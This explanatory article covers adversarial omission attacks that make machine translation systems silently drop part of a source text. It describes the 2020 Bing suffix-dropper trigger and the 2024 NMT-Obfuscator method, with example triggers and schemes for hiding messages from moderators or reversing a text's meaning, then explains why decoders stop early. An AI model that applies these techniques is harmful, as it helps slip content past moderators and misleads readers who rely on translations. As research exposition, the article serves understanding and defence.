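# Attacks that make machine translation silently leave out part of a text

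## What does it mean to make a translation system leave something out?

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one language into another. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) estimate that Google Translate alone translates hundreds of billions of words a day. They suggest that the most common use is getting information, such as a recipe or a government web page, in a language the reader does not know. Such a reader needs the translation to be both correct and complete. In an omission attack, the attacker words a text so that the system translates the first part correctly but skips the rest. The reader gets a fluent translation with no sign that anything is missing.

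Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, published an example that worked on Microsoft's Bing translator in April 2020. The English text began with news that a new iPhone had come out and that Apple's shares had risen 3% early the day before. This was followed by a comma, a string of junk ("kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM") and the words "the revolution begins at 6pm". Bing's German translation ended after the share price, leaving out both the junk and the words that followed it. The German is a little clumsy (it has "um 3% im Kurs", with no word for "up"), but it is a single sentence ending in a full stop, and someone who reads only German has no reason to suspect that the English continued.

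The source text is everything that goes into the system. The hidden passage is the part the attacker wants left untranslated, here the line about the revolution, and the trigger is the junk in front of it. An omission is source content that has no counterpart in the translation. The same trigger also worked on a different text, two sentences about Donald Trump's office and birthplace followed by "the secret code is HX532". Bing translated the sentences about Trump and omitted the code.

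### How a translation model writes, and how it stops

Software first splits the source text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 8,000 to 32,000 entries. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin take from Google's system, "Jet makers feud" becomes "J", "et", "makers", "fe", "ud". This helps explain why the Bing trigger looks odd. Wallace and colleagues searched over tokens, using a model with a single vocabulary for both English and German, so the search could choose fragments like "hl" and German words like "kostenfrei" (free of charge).

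The model has an encoder, which turns the source tokens into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. At each step, the decoder uses these numbers and the tokens it has already written to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the textbook sentence "The green witch arrived", a Spanish decoder writes "llegó", then "la", then "bruja", then "verde".

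Then it has to stop, and it does this by writing one more token. The vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token, and when the decoder picks it, the output is finished. The device goes back at least to Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, whose English-to-French system was the first purely neural one to beat an older phrase-based system by a sizeable margin on a large task. They required every sentence to end with this symbol so that the model could assign probabilities to outputs of any length. If the source is x and the output is y₁ to yₘ, the probability of the whole translation is

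P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) × P(end | x, y₁, …, yₘ).

The last factor, the probability of the end token, is the same kind of prediction as the others. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the vocabulary holds only "yes", "ok" and the end token. At the first step, "yes" has probability 0.5, "ok" has 0.4, and stopping at once has 0.1. The output "ok ok" followed by the end token scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.28, and the empty output scores 0.1. Because the model assigns a probability to stopping at every step, it also predicts the length of a translation, and it can get the length wrong just as it can get a word wrong. This basic procedure doesn't check that each part of the source has a counterpart in the output.

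Jurafsky and Martin note that most translation work treats each sentence independently. A trigger can only suppress text that reaches the model in the same input, so it would fail against a service that translates each sentence separately if the passage to be hidden were in its own sentence. In the Bing example, a comma joins the share price to the junk and no full stop comes before the mention of the revolution, so a service that splits text at full stops would still send all of it to the model as one input.

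Practice has been moving towards longer inputs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the organisers of this translation competition supplied the source texts as whole documents of several paragraphs. *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25* also describes a shift from specialised encoder-decoder models to general-purpose large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Like encoder-decoder models, these write token by token and stop by producing a special token, though neither of the two main omission attacks was built for them.

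### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail in a chosen way. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a modified input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants.

An omission attack reverses this. The attacker adds a whole clause or sentence to the input and wants the output to stay the same. For one of their other attacks, Wallace and colleagues looked for a phrase that would move the translation as far as possible from the original translation. For their omission attack, which they call the universal suffix dropper, they flipped the sign of that objective and looked for a phrase that would change the translation as little as possible.

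An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Attackers with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Those with black-box access can only submit text and read the translation, like any visitor to a translation website. NIST regards white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, as a worst-case test, and black-box attacks as the most practical kind.

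Wallace and colleagues had only black-box access to Bing, so they trained an imitation model, a copy that learned from Bing's translations. They had white-box access to the copy, so they built the trigger on it and then tried the trigger on Bing. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was built on. This attack transferred in 76 of 100 test texts.

### The attack as a formula

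Write x for the innocent text, w for the trigger and t for the hidden passage, and let + mean putting one piece of text after another. If f is the translator, the attacker wants

f(x + w + t) = f(x).

The attacker wants the translation of the whole source text to be the same as the translation of the innocent part alone. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim this way, calling the trigger an "obfuscator" and the hidden passage the "target sentence". The definition fits the 2020 attack equally well.

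The formula requires the trigger to disappear along with the hidden passage, since a stray word in the translation would reveal the attack. The translation of x need not be good, because the formula compares the output with what the system would have produced for x anyway. If the system garbles the share price and drops the revolution, the attack has still succeeded. The formula also assumes that the system would have translated t without the trigger, because if it tends to drop such sentences anyway, the trigger has made no difference.

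Suppose f(x) consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ followed by the end token. To leave out t, the decoder must produce y₁ to yₘ again from the longer source text, and then produce the end token while all of t is still untranslated. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore look for the w that makes this exact output as probable as possible.

Strict equality is an ideal that the researchers' own examples don't quite meet. One example starts from a news item about horse meat in beef products sold by two small British retailers. With the word "this" as the trigger, DeepL, a commercial translator, left the hidden passage out of its French version. But the French for the news item also changed slightly, with the words "de la distribution" appearing only in the second translation. Nobody would notice, and an attacker can accept such differences, so the researchers count near matches as successes.

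The 2024 paper adds a second condition, that the whole source text should read naturally. The researchers measure this with a language model, a system that predicts text and so can register how surprising a given text is. For each token they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, average these over the text, and require the result to stay below a limit β:

L(x + w + t) < β.

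(Perplexity, which they report in their results, is the exponential of the same average.) They rightly call it a rough measure of fluency.

A text can get a low score for surprise and still not make sense to a careful reader, as another of their examples shows. The innocent text reports that the website of the NSA, the American intelligence agency, had been down for at least six hours. The sentence added after it reads, "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." An open English-to-French model of the Marian family translated only the news about the website. The trigger is "Although". The added sentence is grammatical, and most people would read past it, but the "although" makes no sense, because a password being 1234 is no reason to share it.

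Still, this is very different from "kostenfrei übrigens categories". Anyone who reads English can see that something is wrong with the Bing text. Sadrizadeh and colleagues want natural wording so that an automatic filter will not flag the text and the attacker can plausibly deny having meant anything by it.

The 2024 attack is less general than the 2020 one. The 2020 attack was called "universal" because the aim was to find one phrase w that would work for almost any x and any t. An attacker who had such a phrase could paste it in front of any message. The 2024 attack fixes x and t and then searches for a single token that works for that pair, so each new message needs a new search.

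### From the suffix dropper to NMT-Obfuscator

The public history of these attacks is short. Wallace and colleagues posted their paper on April 30, 2020, and presented it that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The suffix dropper was one of four attacks in the paper, much of which is about how to copy a commercial translator. They also reported the vulnerabilities to Google, Bing and Systran, so the screenshots from April 2020 are not evidence of what Bing does now.

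Four years later, Sadrizadeh and colleagues presented NMT-Obfuscator as a poster at a workshop on safe generative AI at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. Three of them worked at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and one at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. They found only the suffix dropper to compare their attack with, and describe it as the one earlier attack with the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do.

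### Where the attacker and the reader stand

In both attacks, the attacker writes or edits the source text and the service translates it as usual, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the service at the time of translation. The victim reads only the translation, but anyone who reads the source text sees all of it, including the hidden passage. The attacker also needs a fair idea of which system and target language the victim will use, because a trigger exploits the behavior of a particular model.

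Two different schemes fit this arrangement. In the first, the sender has a partner who reads the original, and the victim is a third person, perhaps a moderator, who checks the text through a translator. The test messages that Wallace and colleagues wrote resemble this scheme, with secret notes ("i hid the gun", "go to the docks at 5") placed after encyclopedic sentences about tennis or Seattle. Junk text between the two parts would not bother the partner.

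Sadrizadeh and colleagues also consider a second scheme, in which the missing part is crucial to the meaning, so the translation gives the victim a different message. The attacker needs no partner for this. But somebody may later compare the original with the translation and question the difference, so it helps the attacker a good deal if the original looks like ordinary prose and the omission looks like the machine's mistake.

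### What other attackers want from a translator

Most adversarial work on translation has aims other than omission. Some attackers try to make the output far too long, which wastes computing time. NIST classes attacks on a system's energy use and speed as attacks on availability. An omission attack instead fits NIST's category of integrity violations, in which the system keeps running but produces what the attacker wants.

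The most common aim is to lower the quality of the translation in general rather than to cause a particular error. Researchers now do this for benign reasons too. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, altered English sentences to build harder tests for good translators. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model with rewards (reinforcement learning) to write source texts that are hard to translate. Such changes can also cause omissions unintentionally. In one case that Kalikman and colleagues describe, the open model NLLB dropped a full sentence that it had translated correctly before they altered the text.

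Other attackers want to force a particular word into the translation or keep one out. Wallace and colleagues did this to Google Translate by changing one token in a plea for help, so that "it's over 102°F" came out in German as over 22°C, which is room temperature. The German translation includes every part of the message but gives the wrong temperature.

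## How does omission differ from mistranslation?

Many translation evaluators classify errors with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A 2018 draft from W3C's MQM Community Group defined an omission as content that is in the source but missing from the translation, such as a lost paragraph. A mistranslation is content that the translation includes but gets wrong. Undertranslation is wording that is less specific than the source, such as "officer" for a particular military rank.

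A hallucination is information in a translation that is completely unrelated to the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *HalOmi*, a collection of translations in which professional translators marked both hallucinations and omissions. The term is common in research on neural models, but the MQM draft does not list it among its accuracy errors, where the nearest category is "addition".

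Take the sentence "The colonel left the base at noon, and the gates are open." Here are four faulty translations of it, put back into English:

| Error | Translation |
| --- | --- |
| Omission | The colonel left the base at noon. |
| Mistranslation | The colonel left the base at midnight, and the gates are open. |
| Undertranslation | An officer left the base at noon, and the gates are open. |
| Hallucination | The colonel left the base at noon, and the gates are open. His sister plays the violin. |

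The categories overlap more than the table shows. To separate hallucination from mistranslation, Dale and colleagues told their annotators to ask whether the wrong word belongs to the same general category as the source word, whether the two are related in meaning, and whether there is a reasonable explanation for how one led to the other. "Midnight" is clearly a mistranslation, because it replaces the right time with a wrong one. The violin meets none of these criteria, so it is a hallucination. If it had replaced the gates, the annotators would have marked both a hallucination and an omission. In HalOmi, most translations that were almost entirely hallucinated also omitted almost all of the source text.

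A single missing word can count as a mistranslation. In one example from a W3C draft, the source forbids doses of a medicine above 200 mg, but the translation drops the "not" and recommends them. The draft classes this as a mistranslation, presumably because the sentence is still there but now makes a false statement. Researchers also use different terms. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022), a paper on detecting missing and added content, uses "undertranslation" for content that is missing altogether, such as the words "after landing" in its German example.

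Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed classifications of meaning errors in machine-generated text in general and found almost complete agreement that these errors divide into omission, addition and substitution. The classifications differed mainly in how they subdivided those three categories.

### What someone who reads only the translation can notice

W3C's draft separates accuracy from fluency. Evaluators can judge fluency from the translation alone, but they need the source to judge accuracy. Omission and mistranslation are both accuracy errors, so in principle a reader without the source can't identify either. In practice, an accuracy error sometimes makes the translation read oddly enough for a reader to suspect it. A mistranslation has more chances to do this because it leaves wrong words in the text.

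Readers can sometimes notice a mistranslation without knowing the source language. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, checked machine translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. In one passage, Māra has just failed to sway the Buddha, and his daughters ask him which man he is grieving over. They promise to catch that man and bring him under Māra's power. One model had them tell their father, "we will bind you with the snare of lust". Even a reader who knows no Pali can notice that this threat doesn't fit, because the daughters were consoling their father.

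An omission leaves no wrong words in the translation. *ACES* (2022), a set of test cases for automatic translation scores, made its omission examples with a script that deletes a phrase from the source sentence and translates the rest. It then paired the result with the full source sentence as an incorrect translation. The result is an ordinary translation of the shortened sentence and is wrong only as a translation of the full one. The two main omission attacks are designed to produce the same kind of output.

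Omission also happens by accident. One HalOmi source text reads, "However, the discovery of his tomb in 1922 made him a celebrity." The next sentence says that many other tombs were robbed while this one remained almost undisturbed. The Spanish translation translates the first sentence correctly and leaves out the second. Nobody had put a trigger in the text, yet the output has the form an attacker would want, a complete and natural sentence.

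Dale and colleagues discarded garbled translations from their dataset, partly because such text is visibly bad and so doesn't mislead anyone, whereas hallucinations and omissions mostly read well and can mislead readers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *M2PO* that automatic quality scores have a similar problem and often rate partial omissions too highly.

Still, some omissions are noticeable. *XQ-MEval* (2026), another dataset for testing translation scores, warns in its annotation guide that an omission could make a sentence unreadable. This is most likely when the missing words were in the middle of the sentence and its grammar depended on them. A system may also replace the missing text with something wrong. In one HalOmi example, the source sentence says an ice hockey player had two goals and two assists in a win over Atlanta. The Chinese translation leaves out the goals, the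 assists and the score, and says instead that he received two awards in an Atlanta game but did not receive any awards. This contradiction is obvious, although the omission alone would have been hard to spot.

References can expose a gap as well. If a manual continues "After completing this, move to the next step" and the translation has lost the step before, "this" refers to nothing, or to the wrong step. Many accidental omissions can be noticed this way, but the attacks remove the end of the text, so no later sentence refers back to what is missing. Earlier sentences can still make the text look incomplete, for example if a letter says it will give two reasons and gives one, or if a question has no answer after it. But the attacker writes or chooses the earlier sentences and can avoid creating such expectations. In the Bing example, the report that Apple's shares rose 3% gives readers no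 reason to expect news of a revolution.

A difference in length can reveal a large omission, but smaller ones are harder to detect this way. W3C's draft lists a large difference in length as a separate problem, giving the example of a 253-character English sentence with a 51-character German translation. Anyone who saw the two side by side would be suspicious, even without knowing English. Smaller omissions can be hidden by normal differences in length between languages. According to the same draft, German may run 30% longer than its English source. If 1,000 characters of English should become 1,300 of German and the system drops 300 of them, the two texts are equally long even though almost a quarter of the translation is missing. A reader who has only the translation can't compare lengths at all.

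Some mistranslations, like omissions, can't be noticed from the translation alone. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's instructions for translators who were marking dangerous errors, includes a meeting at 8am that becomes a meeting at 8pm. Both are possible times for a meeting, and nothing else in the sentence conflicts with the wrong one. But a wrong time still gives the reader a statement to check, and somebody who plans to attend may ask a colleague to confirm it. If the translation leaves out the meeting altogether, the reader doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

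### Hiding a message and changing one

A missing passage can mislead the reader even when it is an independent message, like the code HX532 that Bing dropped after two sentences about Donald Trump. Those sentences meant the same with or without the code, so the German reader understood them correctly and was wrong only in thinking that the text contained nothing else.

In other texts, the missing passage changes how the reader should take everything before it. If a post describes a miracle cure in three sentences and ends with "it's all fake", a translation that drops the ending recommends the cure the author was mocking, even if every remaining sentence is translated accurately. An evaluator who checked it sentence by sentence would find one omission and no mistranslations.

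The same thing can happen inside a sentence. Specia's instructions include the warning "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus", translated as "You will catch the coronavirus". The remaining words are translated correctly, but the advice is gone and a conditional threat has become an unconditional prediction. Specia tells the translators not to count the omission of "a lot" from "I still like you a lot" as critical, because the sentiment is the same.

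Another of Specia's examples is closer to the code HX532. The source tells someone to stop editing a page and then swears at them, and the translation keeps only the request to stop. The request keeps its meaning, but she classes the deletion as critical because it removes abusive content. A moderator who read only the translation would see no abuse to act on.

The number of words missing from a translation is a poor guide to the harm done. Dale and colleagues call an omission word-level if one or two words are missing, partial if three or more are, and full if all or nearly all are. One of their partial omissions is the phrase "in a way", which disappeared from a sentence about how manufacturers make most televisions to please the general public, with little effect on the meaning. Omitting "It's all fake" would get the same grade, because it is also three words long, but could matter much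 more. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their scale measures the number of words rather than the damage to the meaning.

Metzger and colleagues instead graded the errors in their Pali audit by consequence. An error was major if it would materially mislead someone who relied only on the translation, and minor if the reader could still recover the main meaning. This standard is closer to what matters in an attack, but it needs a judge who understands both texts.

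The two effects also require different text from the attacker. An attacker who wants to hide a message from a moderator only needs the innocent text to be dull, while one who wants to reverse a message needs a message that the victim will believe, and perhaps act on, when its ending is missing.

### How often systems leave things out by accident

If a system is known to drop sentences by accident, a deliberate gap can pass for a routine fault.

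HalOmi is an early source of data on both hallucinations and omissions across many languages. Dale and colleagues knew of earlier sentence-level annotations of both only for German and English. Their dataset covers 18 translation directions, to and from English for five languages with plenty of training data and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and between Spanish and Yoruba in both directions. The translations came from the smallest version of the open model NLLB-200. In every direction, at least 17% of the translations had an omission and at least 5% had a full omission.

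Those percentages are far too high to use as everyday rates. The model rarely made such errors, so the researchers sought them out. Besides a random sample, they picked translations that automatic detectors had scored as suspicious, and they included noisy comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and similar sources as well as cleaner text. The data are good for studying what omissions look like, but they come from a single model.

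Better figures for ordinary output come from WMT24, the 2024 edition of the translation competition, where professional translators marked errors in the systems' translations under the MQM scheme. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, used these annotations to test software that matches words between a document and its translation. They joined the separately annotated English-German and Japanese-Chinese segments back into more than 6,000 translated documents and kept only the marks for omissions and additions. Excluding punctuation, omissions accounted for 0.2% of characters in one language pair and 1.1% in the other.

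On an English page of 3,000 characters, a loss of 0.2% would be one short word, and a loss of 1.1% would be 33 characters, slightly more than "the revolution begins at 6pm". These rates are averages over many systems and don't show how the losses are distributed. A rate of 1.1% could come from small words missing on every page or from a whole paragraph missing occasionally, and only the second resembles an attack. The rates for the two pairs also aren't quite comparable, because a Japanese or Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter.

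Other annotation projects report omissions as a share of errors rather than of text. In the Mandarin part of *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of errors in translation between English and Chinese languages, 14.2% of the marked errors were omissions, 61.2% were mistranslations and 2.3% were additions. Each translation direction used only one model, so the figures may reflect that model as much as the language. But *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* also cites more omissions than additions in expert annotations of English-German and Chinese-English systems from the 2020 competition.

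The Pali audit provides more recent evidence on large language models. In May 2026, Metzger and colleagues gave 1,700 passages from the canon to four flagship models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. The passages were short, with a median of 34 Pali words, and each had three published English translations by Buddhist monks. The models received several passages per request, without the surrounding text, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning as far as the services allowed.

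Checking all 6,800 translations closely would have taken too long, so the researchers first looked for unusual ones. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each passage, they averaged the lists for the three human translations and measured how far the machine translation was from that average. They then divided this distance by the average distance of the human translations from the same point. A score of 1 meant the machine translation was about as far from the average as a typical human one. Three other language models then judged the 1,203 translations that scored above 1.5, without being told who had translated what.

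The judges, by majority, found major errors in 169 of these translations. Omission or truncation was the most common type, with 52 cases, followed by wrong doctrinal terms with 35. But Grok 4.3 produced 48 of those 52 cases, in 2.8% of its 1,700 translations, while the other three models together produced four in 5,100. Among those three models' major errors, omissions were less common than doctrinal mistakes, confusion about who did what to whom, additions and wrong negations.

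Average length would not have revealed this. Grok's translations averaged about 6% longer than the human ones, and Gemini's about 6% shorter. A few dozen incomplete translations can easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,700 passages, especially if the model is wordy elsewhere.

The counts are uncertain. An author with formal training in Pali labelled 300 translations to test the judges. The panel identified 10 of the 15 that the author considered major errors, and a third of the panel's major-error labels did not match the author's. The filter will also have missed some omissions, because a translation that loses one clause may still be close to the human versions. Of the 200 translations the author sampled from below the cutoff, three had major errors of some kind. These errors seem too small to explain a difference of 48 to four, but Pali is an unusual language with heavily repetitive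 texts, and a model that omits material there may omit less from a news article.

Difficult passages don't explain much of the difference. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had such an error from only one of the models judged on that passage. Many of the other models' translations scored below the cutoff and weren't judged, so they may also contain major errors, but no passage was judged to have a major error from all four models. An attacker can therefore pass off an omission as the machine's own mistake much more plausibly with some models than with others.

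## Why can a model stop early and still sound complete?

The formula for a translation's probability has one factor for each token and one for the end-of-sequence token, but none that tracks which source words have been translated. So the model has to learn from examples that the end token should be improbable while part of the source is untranslated.

Phrase-based systems, which neural ones replaced, kept a record of which source words they had translated, as Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*. For a source sentence of four words, the record starts as {0, 0, 0, 0}. Once the decoder has translated the second and third words, it becomes {0, 1, 1, 0}, and the decoder can finish only when it reaches {1, 1, 1, 1}. Such a system could translate a clause badly, but it had to produce something for every clause. A standard neural decoder keeps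 no such record, so it can finish at any step.

### One token against all the others

Suppose the source text is a harmless sentence followed by a hidden passage, and the decoder has just written the full stop at the end of the first sentence's translation. The table gives invented probabilities for the next token, without and with a trigger between the sentence and the passage.

| Next token | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
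| --- | --- | --- |
| End of sequence | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| First word of the hidden passage's translation | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| All other tokens together | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable token. Without the trigger, it picks the first word of the passage's translation and continues from there. With the trigger, it picks the end token and stops, because the end token has a probability of 0.7 and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.3, so none of them can be more probable.

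Even at 0.2, the end token can be the most likely choice, because the probability of stopping all goes to one token, while the probability of continuing is usually split among several ways to begin the next sentence. If the model had split the remaining 0.8 evenly among five possible openings, each would have had 0.16, and greedy decoding would have stopped without any trigger, even though the model put the chance of more text at 80%.

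The trigger doesn't have to change the model's scores very much. The model gives each token a raw score, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Raising the end token's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the odds of stopping from 1:4 to 7:3, which multiplies them by about nine. Adding 2.2 to the end token's raw score does this if all the other scores stay the same.

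The output sounds complete because the decoder predicts each token partly from the words it has already written. In the training data, the end token usually follows a finished sentence, so it tends to be most probable where a reader would accept an ending. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for a Chinese-to-English Marian model's most probable translation at each fixed length up to 12 tokens. The shortest were fragments, but once the length allowed a full sentence, the outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, and the longer ones added detail. A shorter translation from such a model can therefore be fluent English and still omit detail.

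### The bias towards short outputs

Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and never revises earlier choices. Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations and extends them in parallel. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as one of the most widely used methods.

Searching more widely can make early stopping more likely, because every extra token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1. In the example without the trigger, suppose the hidden passage needs nine more tokens after its first word, including the end token, each with a probability of 0.9. Leaving aside the first sentence, which both versions share, the full translation scores 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.194, and the truncated one scores 0.2. Greedy decoding would write the full version,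 because it picks the most probable token at each step, and the passage's first word (0.5) is more probable than the end token (0.2). A beam search that kept both versions to the end would return the truncated one.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a slow search procedure that was guaranteed to find a model's most probable output. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English-to-German Transformer, the network design behind most current translation systems. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, with the end token first. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

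Ordinary decoding never returned an empty translation in Stahlberg and Byrne's test, so users of such a system would not have seen blank ones. Beam search with ten candidates did well because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and that output was often empty. The finding is therefore about the model's probabilities. A second experiment is closer to an omission attack. When they ruled out any output shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable outputs were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the bias favours partial translations as well as empty ones.

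Many systems correct for this with length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, it restored normal translation lengths, but exact search still did no better than plain beam search. They concluded that length normalisation does not fix the fault in the model.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives two reasons why a model can assign relatively high probability to an empty output even when its training data contain no empty translations. The first is label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence by moving a little probability from the correct token to all the others. This slightly lowers the probability of each correct token, and the reductions accumulate over the length of a translation. In the paper's German-to-English model without smoothing,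 a typical 20-word translation had a log-probability of about −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the translation's fell to −10.2, below the empty output's −9.41. Both probabilities were tiny, since a log-probability of −9.41 is a chance of roughly one in 12,000.

The effect was modest, however. When Shi and colleagues turned smoothing on, empty outputs rose from 43% to 52.5% of the test sentences with a very wide beam of 512. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that smoothing usually makes the problem worse, and that the problem is much less common in models that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero.

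The second reason matters more. A model uses the same end token after 5 words as after 50, so what it learns about stopping at one length partly carries over to lengths where it has never seen a translation stop. When Shi and colleagues trained models with 512 end tokens, one for each output length, empty outputs from the German-to-English model fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search on later models. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of inputs to their Marian model, which belongs to the family that Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked in 2024. They also tested LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, on general instructions rather than translations, and the rate was 70.7%. It was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B that were trained further to answer instructions. That training evidently helps a lot, since its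 examples always contain a full answer. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

Yoshida and colleagues also argue that a perfectly trained model could have this bias. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples has one of ten bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as ε is below one third. But a long text may have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good translations. Each would be extremely improbable, so ε would have to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for a good translation to remain the most probable output. A model that learned the data exactly would give some bad output the top score even if only one training example in a trillion were bad.

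### Training pairs with part of the translation missing

Faulty examples of this kind are easy to find in real data. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), examines Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems. In the German-English part, about 7,400 of the 1.9 million pairs (0.39%) have German text but no English text. The longest of these German texts is 884 characters.

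A simple filter can remove empty translations, but truncated ones, which Europarl also contains, are harder to catch. In one, the German for "And the lyrics continue:" is translated only as "And". In another, a numbered item about aid to Iran after an earthquake is translated only as "(1)". Yoshida doesn't estimate how many such pairs there are. He suggests that stray end tokens in these examples could lead a model to expect them elsewhere, including at the very start of an output.

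Shi and colleagues found some experimental evidence linking messy data to early endings. For each source length in their English-German data, they kept only the pairs with the most common translation lengths. With no filter, 42.5% of the outputs were empty in the wide-beam test. When they kept the most common 75% of lengths, this fell to 20%, and with 50% it fell to 1%. The filter would have removed many truncated translations, but it also removed sound translations that were unusually short or long, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the truncated ones.

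Truncated pairs could explain why particular words act as triggers. If such pairs often share a feature, such as a list number or a fragment in the wrong language, a model could learn to stop early when that feature appears. The Bing trigger added German words and word fragments to an English text, and badly matched web pages might contain similar material. This explanation is a guess, because neither attack paper looked for such pairs and Bing's training data are private.

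### Models trained on single sentences

Translation models also learn how long an output should be. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, first showed this with a task unrelated to language. They trained a Transformer to copy strings of 11 to 15 characters. It correctly copied all new strings of those lengths, but only 62.6% of shorter strings and none of the strings with 16 to 20 characters.

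They then divided a large English-Czech collection by the length of the Czech side and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on short translations produced short translations, whatever the input. One source sentence said that a company did not collect its mail and had closed its official headquarters in Žižkov more than six years earlier. The model trained on outputs of up to ten tokens produced Czech roughly meaning "The company does not gather mail and closed official headquarters." The translation omits the place and the date and has a grammatical slip or two, but it reads like a finished sentence.

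This is an extreme case, because no ordinary system trains only on ten-token outputs. The model that Variš and Bojar trained on the whole collection was among the best at every length they compared. But about three quarters of their training pairs of up to 80 tokens had 20 tokens or fewer on the Czech side, so even a mixed collection consists mostly of short examples. They also found that joining short sentences into long training examples worked about as well as using real long sentences, except when the pieces were very short.

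In a follow-up, *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) tested more string tasks and found that the length of the segments inside a sequence can matter as much as its total length. They suggest that a model learns the task together with the typical shape of its examples, and often follows the shape when the two conflict.

In a collection of single sentences, the end token usually follows the first full stop in a translation. A model trained on such data and given two sentences has to continue past a point where its examples nearly always stopped. This would make the end token more likely, even before any attack, at the point where an attacker trying to omit the second sentence wants the translation to stop.

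### Attention and the missing record

A decoder generates each token using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the source contributes to that token. If the decoder never gives much weight to the last clause of the source, it may finish without translating that clause.

Tu and colleagues studied this in a recurrent network, the design that came before the Transformer. Two evaluators checked its English translations of 200 Chinese sentences and found that 25% of the source words had no translation. Much of the loss came from long sentences in which the system left out whole clauses. One source sentence covered a basketball player's scoring average, his operation three weeks before, and his team's record of four wins and eight losses since. The output garbled the average, mentioned the operation and stopped there.

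To fix this, they gave the network a running total of the attention each source word had received. This is weaker than the old phrase-based record because it only influences later attention and does not prevent the decoder from stopping. The share of untranslated words fell to 16.7%. The basketball translation now included something about the team, but it rendered the wins and losses as "the period of 4 to 8".

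A 25% loss would be very bad for a current system, but these networks had far less training data. The remedy is also hard to apply to Transformers, because a Transformer has many sets of attention weights across several layers and no single total to track. But its decoder has no built-in record of which parts of the source it has covered, so it still depends on what it has learned about when to stop.

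### Evidence from newer models

Some translation models still stop early. Mercado-Campos and Palmer (2026), in *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT*, built a translator between Spanish and a variety of Nawatl spoken in Mexico City. On short inputs, the system sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. They first suspected the compression they used to speed up the model, but the fault appeared at every level of precision. When they widened the beam from four candidates to eight, the fault no longer appeared on their test set.

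This is the opposite of what the length bias predicts, because the complete word had the better overall score and the narrow search discarded it too soon. An early ending can therefore come from the search as well as from the model's probabilities, and fixing one cause can make the other worse. Half a word is also much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

Research on large language models has concentrated on long documents. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that, for the ten longest documents, machine translations made in a single request were clearly shorter than human ones. The paper attributes this to omissions. Translating piece by piece reduced the gap. Length alone is indirect evidence of omissions, because a concise translation is also short.

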